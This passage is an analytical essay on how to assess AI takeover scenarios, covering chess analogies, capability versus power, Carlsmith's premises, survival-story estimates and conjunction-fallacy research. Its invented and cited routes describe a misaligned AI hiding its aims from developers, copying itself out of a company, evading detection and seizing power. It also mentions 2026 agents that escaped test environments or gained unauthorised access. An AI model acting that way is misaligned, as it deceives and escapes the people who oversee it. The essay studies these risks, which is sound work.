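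titotal thinks that several features of the real world help the more intelligent side more than chess does, including secrets, new technology and betrayal. On the other hand, if people discover a hostile AI early, it could face all the world's armies while still relying on humans for electricity. One reader objected that a competent AI would not let anyone discover it early, because detecting deceit is itself a battle of brains. This is plausible for a very capable system, but less so for the weaker ones that will probably come before it, some of which may try and fail.

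Chess also has clear boundaries. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Developers would like to be equally sure of what AI agents won't do, but they can be wrong about what a system can reach, as they were when models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

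### Winning by definition

Critics can accept everything Yudkowsky says about chess and still object that the argument for takeover is circular. A well-known 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Taken to its limit, this makes a superintelligence something that achieves its goals almost anywhere, including in a world full of people trying to stop it, so it would win by definition. A defender could answer any proposed obstacle by replying that a system unable to get past it wouldn't be superintelligent. No objection could then count against the claim, but we would learn nothing from it about any machine that somebody might build.

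People who expect AI to bring progress can make the same mistake. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers of speculative non-fiction treat artificial general intelligence less as a technology than as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the faults of human institutions.

Defenders can avoid the circularity by keeping to the usual definition of superintelligence, which is about mental tasks, not winning. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares do this. Their claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is therefore not true by definition, just as it isn't true by definition that Kasparov will win his next game, because people learned how good he was from his earlier ones. But the claim needs an argument that superiority at mental tasks is enough to win.

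Defenders don't have to claim that the AI would be perfect. Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions that beginners can see are drawn, and it still beats every human. Defenders also don't have to deny that some tasks are too hard for any intelligence. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Heninger and Johnson discuss chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an initial error *ε* grows as *ε*e^(*λt*), where *λ* is the growth rate, and the forecast is ruined once the error reaches size Δ. This happens at time *t* = ln(Δ/*ε*)/*λ*. Measuring ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only a fixed amount, ln(10)/*λ*, however precise the measurements already were. Weather simulations currently become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson suggest that human behaviour may be unpredictable in a similar way, which would make people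 harder to manipulate.

Readers of their essay replied that an AI wouldn't need to predict everything. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps hitting it back to where the flippers can control it. Others pointed out that people manipulate one another without such forecasts. These are good replies, and they also show why it helps to admit limits. An AI that has to keep correcting its plans needs continued access to the world, which somebody could try to cut off.

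### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, challenge the assumption that superior intelligence is enough. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and divide it into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model could be better than a bank's directors at choosing investments and still be unable to move any money because nobody had given it access to the accounts.

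Narayanan and Kapoor use a diagram to illustrate their disagreement with the superintelligence view. As dkalish explains it in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who hold that view think more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that capability inevitably brings power, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. Kapoor made the same point on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saying that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the world.

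One reply is that people will make those choices. In Critch's story, companies hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise fall behind, so institutions transfer the power themselves. Another reply is that a sufficiently capable system can take power that nobody has given it. A skilled hacker can break into a bank's systems without being given a password, and a skilled liar may persuade an employee to reveal one. The AI agents that gained unauthorised access to computers in 2026 did this on a small scale.

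Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people built and ran those agents, and that people discovered what the agents had done. This is true, but it leaves open how much power a more capable system could gain before anyone took it back. Part of their position also assumes what their opponents dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, quotes them as rejecting "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". Someone who expects AI to become such an agent will not find the distinction between capability and power very reassuring. Still, the distinction shows that an author has to argue for the step from one to the other, and describing a route is one of the more direct ways to do so.

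Dubber and Lazar have a more practical complaint. They think AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control vaguely and from general principles, without evidence about particular systems. In their view, this work shows that a catastrophe is conceivable without telling anyone what to do about it, and makes it seem acceptable to wait for clearer evidence. They say even recent surveys of AI risk don't specify how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage. Their own route involves military cyberweapons and requires no superintelligence. From it they derive specific recommendations, such as keeping these weapons away from rogue actors, researching defences against them and giving critical infrastructure backups that work without computers.

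Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their general argument does guide action. If a superintelligence would win by some route, nobody should build one. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down the research. The treaty would take effect before any takeover began, so they don't need to know which route the AI would take. They can also reject the suggestion that people could safely wait, because the first clear evidence might be the takeover itself.

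This answers Dubber and Lazar only if the recommendation is to stop, because a general argument can't favour one safeguard over another. Even then, the treaty would be so expensive that a government could reasonably ask for more than an analogy with chess.

### What a refusal still has to supply

If an author doesn't name a route, readers still need to know what kind of AI the claim is about. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources this would take. Saying that the AI will be "smarter than us" answers neither question. The size of the gap matters a great deal. In chess, an 800-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.99, but a 50-point lead gives only 0.57, and the details of a match with the smaller lead are clearly worth discussing.

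The author also has to say why the AI would win. Kraus lists several of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also store more information, copy itself within minutes, and might discover strategies that no human can anticipate. Speed, memory and copying are good reasons because anyone can check them against existing computers. The Leela games also suggest that speed matters, since the engine did much worse when people had more time. But Kraus doubts that an AI could develop new weapons as fast as it thinks, since it would still have to do experiments. The appeal to unknown strategies adds little by itself, because the critic is asking whether such strategies exist and would work.

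A better refusal might look like this, with invented figures and results:

> The AI can do any work that people do at a computer, at least as well as the best specialist. It runs as 100,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. It can't make physical goods without people or machines to work for it, and it stops if its data centres lose power. We expect it to defeat a government that doesn't yet know the AI is hostile, because similar but weaker systems have repeatedly beaten expert teams in realistic exercises, despite starting with less money and access.

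This names no route, but a critic can ask whether 100,000 copies is realistic, how closely the exercises resembled a real conflict, and what happened when the defenders had more warning. An author without results from such exercises will have to offer weaker grounds and should be less confident.

It would also help to describe a situation in which people would win. For example, the author might concede that people would beat an AI if its operators discovered its plans while it still ran in a single building and they could cut the power. Someone who thinks the AI would win even then needs stronger evidence. If the author can't think of any starting position from which the AI would lose, the claim has probably become true by definition again.

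## Working out what each added detail costs in probability

Once an author names a route, a critic can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The product is usually small, and it estimates the chance of that one route, though critics sometimes treat it as the chance of any AI takeover. Its accuracy also depends on the estimates for the individual steps.

### The price of one route

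The conjunction rule only sets an upper limit on the probability of a route. For a route with two steps, A and B, the chain rule gives the actual figure:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A happens. For a longer route, the critic multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, each given the steps before it. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and ten at 0.7 each give about 0.03. An author can therefore think every step is likely even though the whole story probably won't happen.

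How much a detail lowers a story's probability depends on what the story already contains. Suppose an AI needs money and has a 95% chance of getting some. The author then specifies that the AI steals the money, which has a 50% probability if it gets any, and that the victim is a cryptocurrency exchange, which has a 40% probability if there is a theft. Multiplying the three figures gives 19%, so these two details cut the story's probability by four-fifths without making the AI any more dangerous. Adding that the AI spreads the stolen money over many accounts would barely lower the probability further, because nearly any competent thief would do that.

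Each step's probability should be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose that, considered separately, there is a 30% chance that developers miss a model's hidden aims and a 30% chance that they let it run their servers. Developers who have missed the aims will trust the model more, so the second figure should perhaps be 70%. The chance of both is then 21%, rather than the 9% that comes from multiplying the original figures. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If the AI begins by causing a blackout, investigators will start looking for the culprit, which lowers the probability of any later step that needs secrecy.

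### Many routes to one outcome

Stockfish would almost certainly beat Carlsen over a long match, yet any exact sequence of moves it might win by has a probability close to zero. Takeover could be similar. Suppose there are twenty routes to takeover, each with a 1% chance, and no two can both happen. The chance of a takeover is then 20%. A critic who shows that the published route has a 1% chance has not addressed the other nineteen.

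Adding the probabilities works only if the routes are mutually exclusive. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they can occur together. An AI that had slowly acquired great power might also find a way to make itself far more capable, and simple addition would count that future twice. The general rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the last term removes the double counting. If the twenty routes were independent, so that one happening did not change the probability of the others, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18.

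That correction is small, but a step that every route needs can make a much larger difference. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of getting a copy of itself out of the company, and that once it is out, each of the twenty routes independently has a 10% chance of working. Each route still has a probability of 0.01, and adding them still gives 0.20. But the true probability that at least one route works can't exceed 0.10, because they all depend on the escape. It is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 0.088. Twenty more routes would raise this only to about 0.099, while security that cut the chance of escape to 1% would bring it below 0.01.

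An author who doesn't know how the routes overlap can still give a range. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, if any one of several conditions would cause a disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as each of them. It is also no more probable than the sum of their probabilities. For the twenty routes, the range is 0.01 to 0.20.

Precautions can also link routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay about possible AI disasters, warns that a measure against one scenario may amplify another. Some dangers favor restricting advanced models to governments and trusted parties, but the danger that a few people will concentrate power favors distributing them widely. Blocking a route may therefore lower the total probability by less than that route's share.

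### Carlsmith's six premises

An author can multiply the probabilities of steps general enough to cover nearly all routes to takeover, instead of listing the routes. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

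| Premise | Probability given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
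| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final premise concerns how bad a takeover would be, so the chance of the takeover itself is the 5.4% above it. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warns that his numbers are unstable. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. AI has advanced a lot since 2021, so someone might now give the first premise 95%. Keeping his other numbers, they would get 7.5% for all six premises.

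None of the premises names a company or a weapon. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that might help or limit a power-seeking AI, including hacking, money, paid human labour and secrecy, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular combination of them. A story that specified one combination would be less likely, because its probability would be the 5.4% multiplied by the chance of exactly that combination.

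Open Philanthropy asked other people to review a draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the results. The twelve published estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, a factor of nearly four million. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace gave only 10% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and 95% to highly damaging failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% to the first and 10% to the second. Their overall estimates alone would not show this disagreement, and the two would presumably have wanted different evidence.

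### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity could survive and calculate the chance that all of them fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
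- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops an accident unless it passes through a hole, and to coins that humanity tosses one after another until one lands heads. The chance of destruction is the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that, and so on.

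If each story has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who considers alignment the most likely story, and assigns 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, gets 21.6%. The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5% and 25%. It puts the range at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, since 0.75^4 is 0.316.

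Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of some plateau can keep the total risk below 5% only by believing that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases, where AI becomes extremely powerful. This calculation is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without saying which survival story they expect.

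Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years, while his stop at 2070. They include destruction by terrorists using AI, which he leaves out, and exclude futures in which AIs rule politically but leave people free in their personal lives, though many would call that a takeover. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition of the risk lowers the estimate because some disasters are then counted in another category. People who expect the same future can therefore report different numbers if they define the risk differently.

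The four survival stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. In this example, early success at oversight prevents the cultural plateau, so anyone who had estimated the probabilities of the two stories separately would have been too optimistic.

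### How the breakdown moves the answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares complains that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%. An argument with *n* steps towards catastrophe then gives a probability of about 1 in 2^*n*, whatever its subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three steps of a shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between the two, so Soares suspects that it resulted from the argument's format.

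Soares then applies the same kind of argument to survival. He suggests that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture to be alive in 2070. Someone trying to sound uncertain might assign these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't his own figures, but they show how the same caution can make catastrophe look likely. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for two imaginary readers, one who assigns 50% to every claim and one who assigns 20%.

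| Argument | Claims to judge | 50% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, long version | Six steps towards catastrophe | 1.6% | 0.006% |
| Carlsmith, short version | Three steps towards catastrophe | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Four ways to survive, any of which is enough | 6.25% | 41% |
| Soares | Three conditions for survival, all of them necessary | 87.5% | 99.2% |

The 20% reader is a familiar sort of sceptic, who doubts any specific claim about the future. This person thinks the danger is negligible when given Carlsmith's premises, but should be terrified when given the survival stories instead. Cappelen and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. But moving the burden changes the probability without adding evidence, so a sceptic is entitled to move it back.

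Each estimate also depends on what its list leaves out. Carlsmith's premises are sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary, so his product is a minimum estimate of the risk. The list of survival stories may be incomplete, and adding a missing one would lower the estimate of doom. If Soares's three conditions are necessary, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%. Carlsmith disputes that they are. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. If humanity were certain to survive when all three conditions held and had a 20% chance otherwise, the chance of survival would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%.

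Soares's own estimates gave different totals under different breakdowns. His estimates for the three-premise version multiply to 77%, and his quick estimates for the six premises multiply to 69%. He thought both totals were too low. Carlsmith avoided such a gap by adjusting his figures until every version came to about 5%, which makes them consistent but doesn't show that 5% is correct.

### Alternatives within each step

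Soares and others think takeover is disjunctive, meaning that many routes lead to it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, agrees with critics that the usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, has "lots of burdensome details". He responds by listing alternatives to those details. The AI might escape by manipulating someone or by exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners might release it to make money, or keep it confined but follow its advice so faithfully that it is in charge anyway. It might not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare.

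These alternatives make individual steps more probable, but the AI still has to complete every step. Suppose three independent ways of gaining freedom have chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 72%. If the AI also needs the ability to take over (50%) and a reason to do it (30%), the total is about 11%. Adding more ways to gain freedom could not raise the total above 15%. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, MIRI, makes a disjunctive argument for the ability step. It argues that AI has several advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. An author who accepts this still needs a separate argument about what the AI would want.

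Routes also have to lead to the same outcome before their probabilities can be added. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak AIs rebel early because each fears that a stronger one will act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This is a disaster but not a takeover, so its probability doesn't count toward the probability of a takeover.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that many things have to go right and that humanity could fail at any of them. The world has to give a careful organisation enough time, researchers have to spot every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure.

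He anticipates the reply that the requirements are correlated, and accepts it. A civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, so making the list longer can't push the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. Suppose there are ten requirements and a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it meets each requirement with probability 95%, and if it isn't, with probability 30%. Humanity then survives with a probability of about 6%. Treating the requirements as independent, each with the average probability of 36.5%, would give 0.004%. The same applies to a takeover story if one hidden fact, such as the AI being an excellent liar, would help with every step.

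titotal commented that Soares had left out a premise, namely that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, answered that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since most people can't even multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. That is a reason to expect AI to outthink people, but critics like Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask how it gets from there to power. titotal was right that the premise needed a number.

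### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky names the mistake of multiplying conditional probabilities that are too low. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four, those figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Whatever had helped him pass the early stages was likely to help him pass the rest.

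Yudkowsky thinks such estimates usually go wrong in three ways. People who only imagine the early stages succeeding change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the same idea, adds that these arguments may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed account more probable than a less detailed version of it.

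A single upset is weak evidence against a method, and Yudkowsky admits that he was writing after the fact. He also called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. His reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), points out that each estimate was conditional on the earlier ones, as a footnote in the original post explained. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that the various "other" problems in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure, a figure he later corrected.

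Kaufman thinks the method is generally good. Businesses often use it to predict what share of people will get through a series of steps, and he says it does much better than a single guess. But businesses can check each step against real customers, while forecasters have no record of attempted takeovers to check against. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes someone from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who says the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

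Other commenters disliked the name. One asked whether the fallacy was splitting an event into stages at all, or only making the mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. The ambiguity matters for takeover scenarios because an author could dismiss any criticism of a ten-step story as an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy. Some stories really are improbable, such as Carlsmith's example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. An author who accuses a critic of the fallacy should be able to say which conditional estimate is too low, or which alternative the critic missed.

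Disjunctive arguments are prone to the opposite error. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%, but if each has a 5% chance, it is only 40%. Few readers can tell a 5% route from a 20% one, and authors who call takeover disjunctive often give no figures.

### Checking an estimate

A writer or reviewer can avoid most of these mistakes with some simple bookkeeping. Before doing any multiplication, they should write down a direct estimate for the route as a whole. They should then list the steps, merging any step that another one already implies and leaving out choices that make no difference to the outcome. For an invented story about an AI that escapes and takes over by 2040, the list might be:

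| Step | Probability given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| It is misaligned and the company doesn't notice | 40% | 28% |
| It gets a copy of itself out of the company | 50% | 14% |
| It obtains money and people to work for it | 90% | 12.6% |
| Nobody stops it before it holds decisive power | 50% | 6.3% |

Next they should mark which steps depend on one another and why. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests looking for the best explanation for the earlier successes, since it may also change the later estimates. An AI that has fooled its developers and escaped from their computers is probably very good at avoiding detection. A reviewer who had been picturing an ordinary hacker might therefore raise the last figure from 50% to 80%, which brings the product to about 10%.

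The next step is to compare the product with the direct estimate. When 21 forecasters with strong track records assessed Carlsmith's premises for the company Good Judgment, their median estimates for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. A group's median for the whole argument needn't equal the product of its medians for the premises, so this doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave Carlsmith figures that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. He may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and a reviewer who finds a gap like this should ask whether that explains it.

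Suppose the direct estimate for the invented story was 15%. The product might be too low because a conditional estimate is still too low, or the 15% might be too high because the story was vivid. Neither number is automatically more reliable, and a reviewer who can't reconcile them should report both. If the same reviewer puts the chance of takeover by any route at 25%, at least ten points must come from futures where the AI never needs to escape, such as ones where companies put it in charge. A reviewer who can't think of any such futures should lower the 25% or explain why they assign so much of it to routes nobody has thought of.

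## Allowing for how detail changes readers' beliefs

A reviewer's direct estimate for a route can be too high because the story was vivid. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, and professional forecasters make it too.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from companies, universities and research institutes. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. These averages break the conjunction rule, since any future that contains both events also contains the suspension.

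Students also judged a more detailed natural disaster to be more likely. Half of a group of 245 undergraduates estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%. When forecasters considered a 30% drop in American oil consumption, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices raised their average estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this increase was smaller than in the Polish case because a big drop in consumption makes people think of prices anyway. If so, a detail raises an estimate most when readers would not have thought of it themselves.

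They explain the error as the influence of an easier, related question. It is easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both events. People give a high answer to the easier question, and this raises their estimate for the harder one.

No forecaster was openly inconsistent, because each saw only one version. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The group that read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was vivid, or the other group may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of a reason for a break. Critics of takeover scenarios will prefer the first explanation, which suggests that *AI 2027* alarms people partly because each event leads so neatly to the next, while defenders will prefer the second, which suggests that people who dismiss the bare core claim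 haven't thought of a route. A reader who gives 1% to an AI takeover by any means, and later gives 3% to one particular route, has to change at least one of these numbers, and the 1% may be the one that is wrong.

### Motives and plans

Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. The students ranked possibilities that included his having killed one of his employees, and some were given a motive for the killing, "to prevent him from talking to the police". The share who thought the killing more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50% with it. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act well, seems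 fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader.

Takeover stories contain many motives like this. "The AI crashes the stock market" sounds arbitrary until the author adds that it does so to bankrupt the one company that could detect it. The motive makes the crash more believable, even though a crash for that particular reason can't be more probable than a crash for any reason.

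Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. Readers see that each step will probably go right and overlook how the many small chances of failure add up. This supports critics of takeover stories, most of which follow an AI whose plan works. The warning also applies to critics who describe, step by step, how regulators and companies will keep AI under control.

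### Are these really mistakes?

Most of the argument over these findings has been about a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

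Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. If a probability is a frequency, as many statisticians hold, a single event such as Linda's career has no probability. Other critics say that people interpret ordinary words sensibly, and may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", or "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist.

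Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these possibilities. When they changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which option people would bet on to win $10, without mentioning probability, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although that bet can win only if a bet on the plain bank teller would also win. In a separate study, practising physicians ranked a pair of symptoms as more likely than the less likely of the two alone 91% of the time. Of the 62 physicians asked, 60 confirmed that they had not taken a symptom listed alone to be the patient's only one.

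Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, also found the fallacy when they gave people descriptions like Linda's. It was larger when a separate group thought the detailed category fit the person much better than the plain one did.

But the size of the effect depends a lot on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Statistical training also helped. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements side by side.

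These criticisms weaken the Linda result more than the Polish one. Forecasters whose question didn't mention the invasion could hardly have read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion". Gigerenzer's objection still applies, since the forecasts were about a one-time event, and it applies equally to an AI takeover. Someone who accepts it should stop giving probabilities for takeover, whether high or low. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they designed their questions to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

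They also point out that a less probable statement can be more useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful to someone setting a budget. A reader who finds *AI 2027* better than a slogan may simply mean that it is more informative, which isn't a fallacy.

### Naming the parts

A scenario can also add detail by listing several routes. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for one hypothesis and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

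P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Breaking a hypothesis into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes it seem more likely because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to discount possibilities that were not spelled out.

Suppose a reader gives "AI takes over" a support of 2 and "people stay in charge" a support of 8, and so puts the chance of takeover at 20%. An author then lists several routes to takeover, which doubles its support to 4 and raises the reader's estimate to 4/12, or 33%. If a critic then lists several ways people might stay in charge, and doubles that support to 16, the estimate returns to 20%. Neither the author nor the critic has produced new evidence, yet the reader's final view may depend on which of them made the longer list.

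Probability estimates for the separate parts of an event also tend to add up to more than an estimate for the whole. An author who estimates the probability of many routes one at a time will therefore tend to overestimate their total, which makes disjunctive arguments even easier to inflate. However, *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions in which the parts add up to less than the whole.

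Unpacking can even lower an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples of a category made no difference to its judged probability, while naming untypical ones reduced it. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, students thought "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but asthma and flu are not the causes that most people think of first. According to *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, Sloman and colleagues think that people may consider the named examples in place of the ones they would have thought of themselves.

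An author who writes that an AI might take over "by founding a religion, buying a shipping line or in some other way" could therefore persuade readers less than one who names no route. The last four words cover every other possibility, but readers may judge the claim by the religion and the shipping line. This finding supports defenders' complaint that critics reject the core claim because one published story seemed odd. It also gives defenders less reason to publish a list of familiar routes, because typical examples didn't raise estimates in these experiments. Support theory predicts that they would, and Sloman and colleagues conclude that the theory can't explain their results as it stands.

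### What readers can picture

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an added cause or list. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine an outcome of the coming presidential election, such as a Jimmy Carter win. Outcomes seemed more likely to people who had imagined them. In another study, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining can also affect what people do. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later offered it.

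The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. If so, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). Imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if they could picture it easily, and less likely if they couldn't.

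Critics who blame science fiction for fear of AI can cite these studies, because almost everyone can picture a robot uprising like the one in "Terminator". Defenders can also cite them, because the gradual loss of control that Christiano described has no villain or decisive moment, and readers may underrate it if they can't picture it. A demand to explain "how, exactly" could also mislead people. If the person answering gives up halfway through describing a takeover, the audience may take the difficulty of imagining one as a sign that it won't happen.

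A vivid, familiar story can raise belief in the core claim, and a strange one can lower it, even when neither contains any evidence. But a story can also give readers good reason to change their minds. Someone who thought no route to takeover existed learns something from reading one that survives scrutiny. It is hard to separate that lesson from the effect of how the story is told. One way to check is to ask whether a dull list of the same steps would have been just as persuasive.

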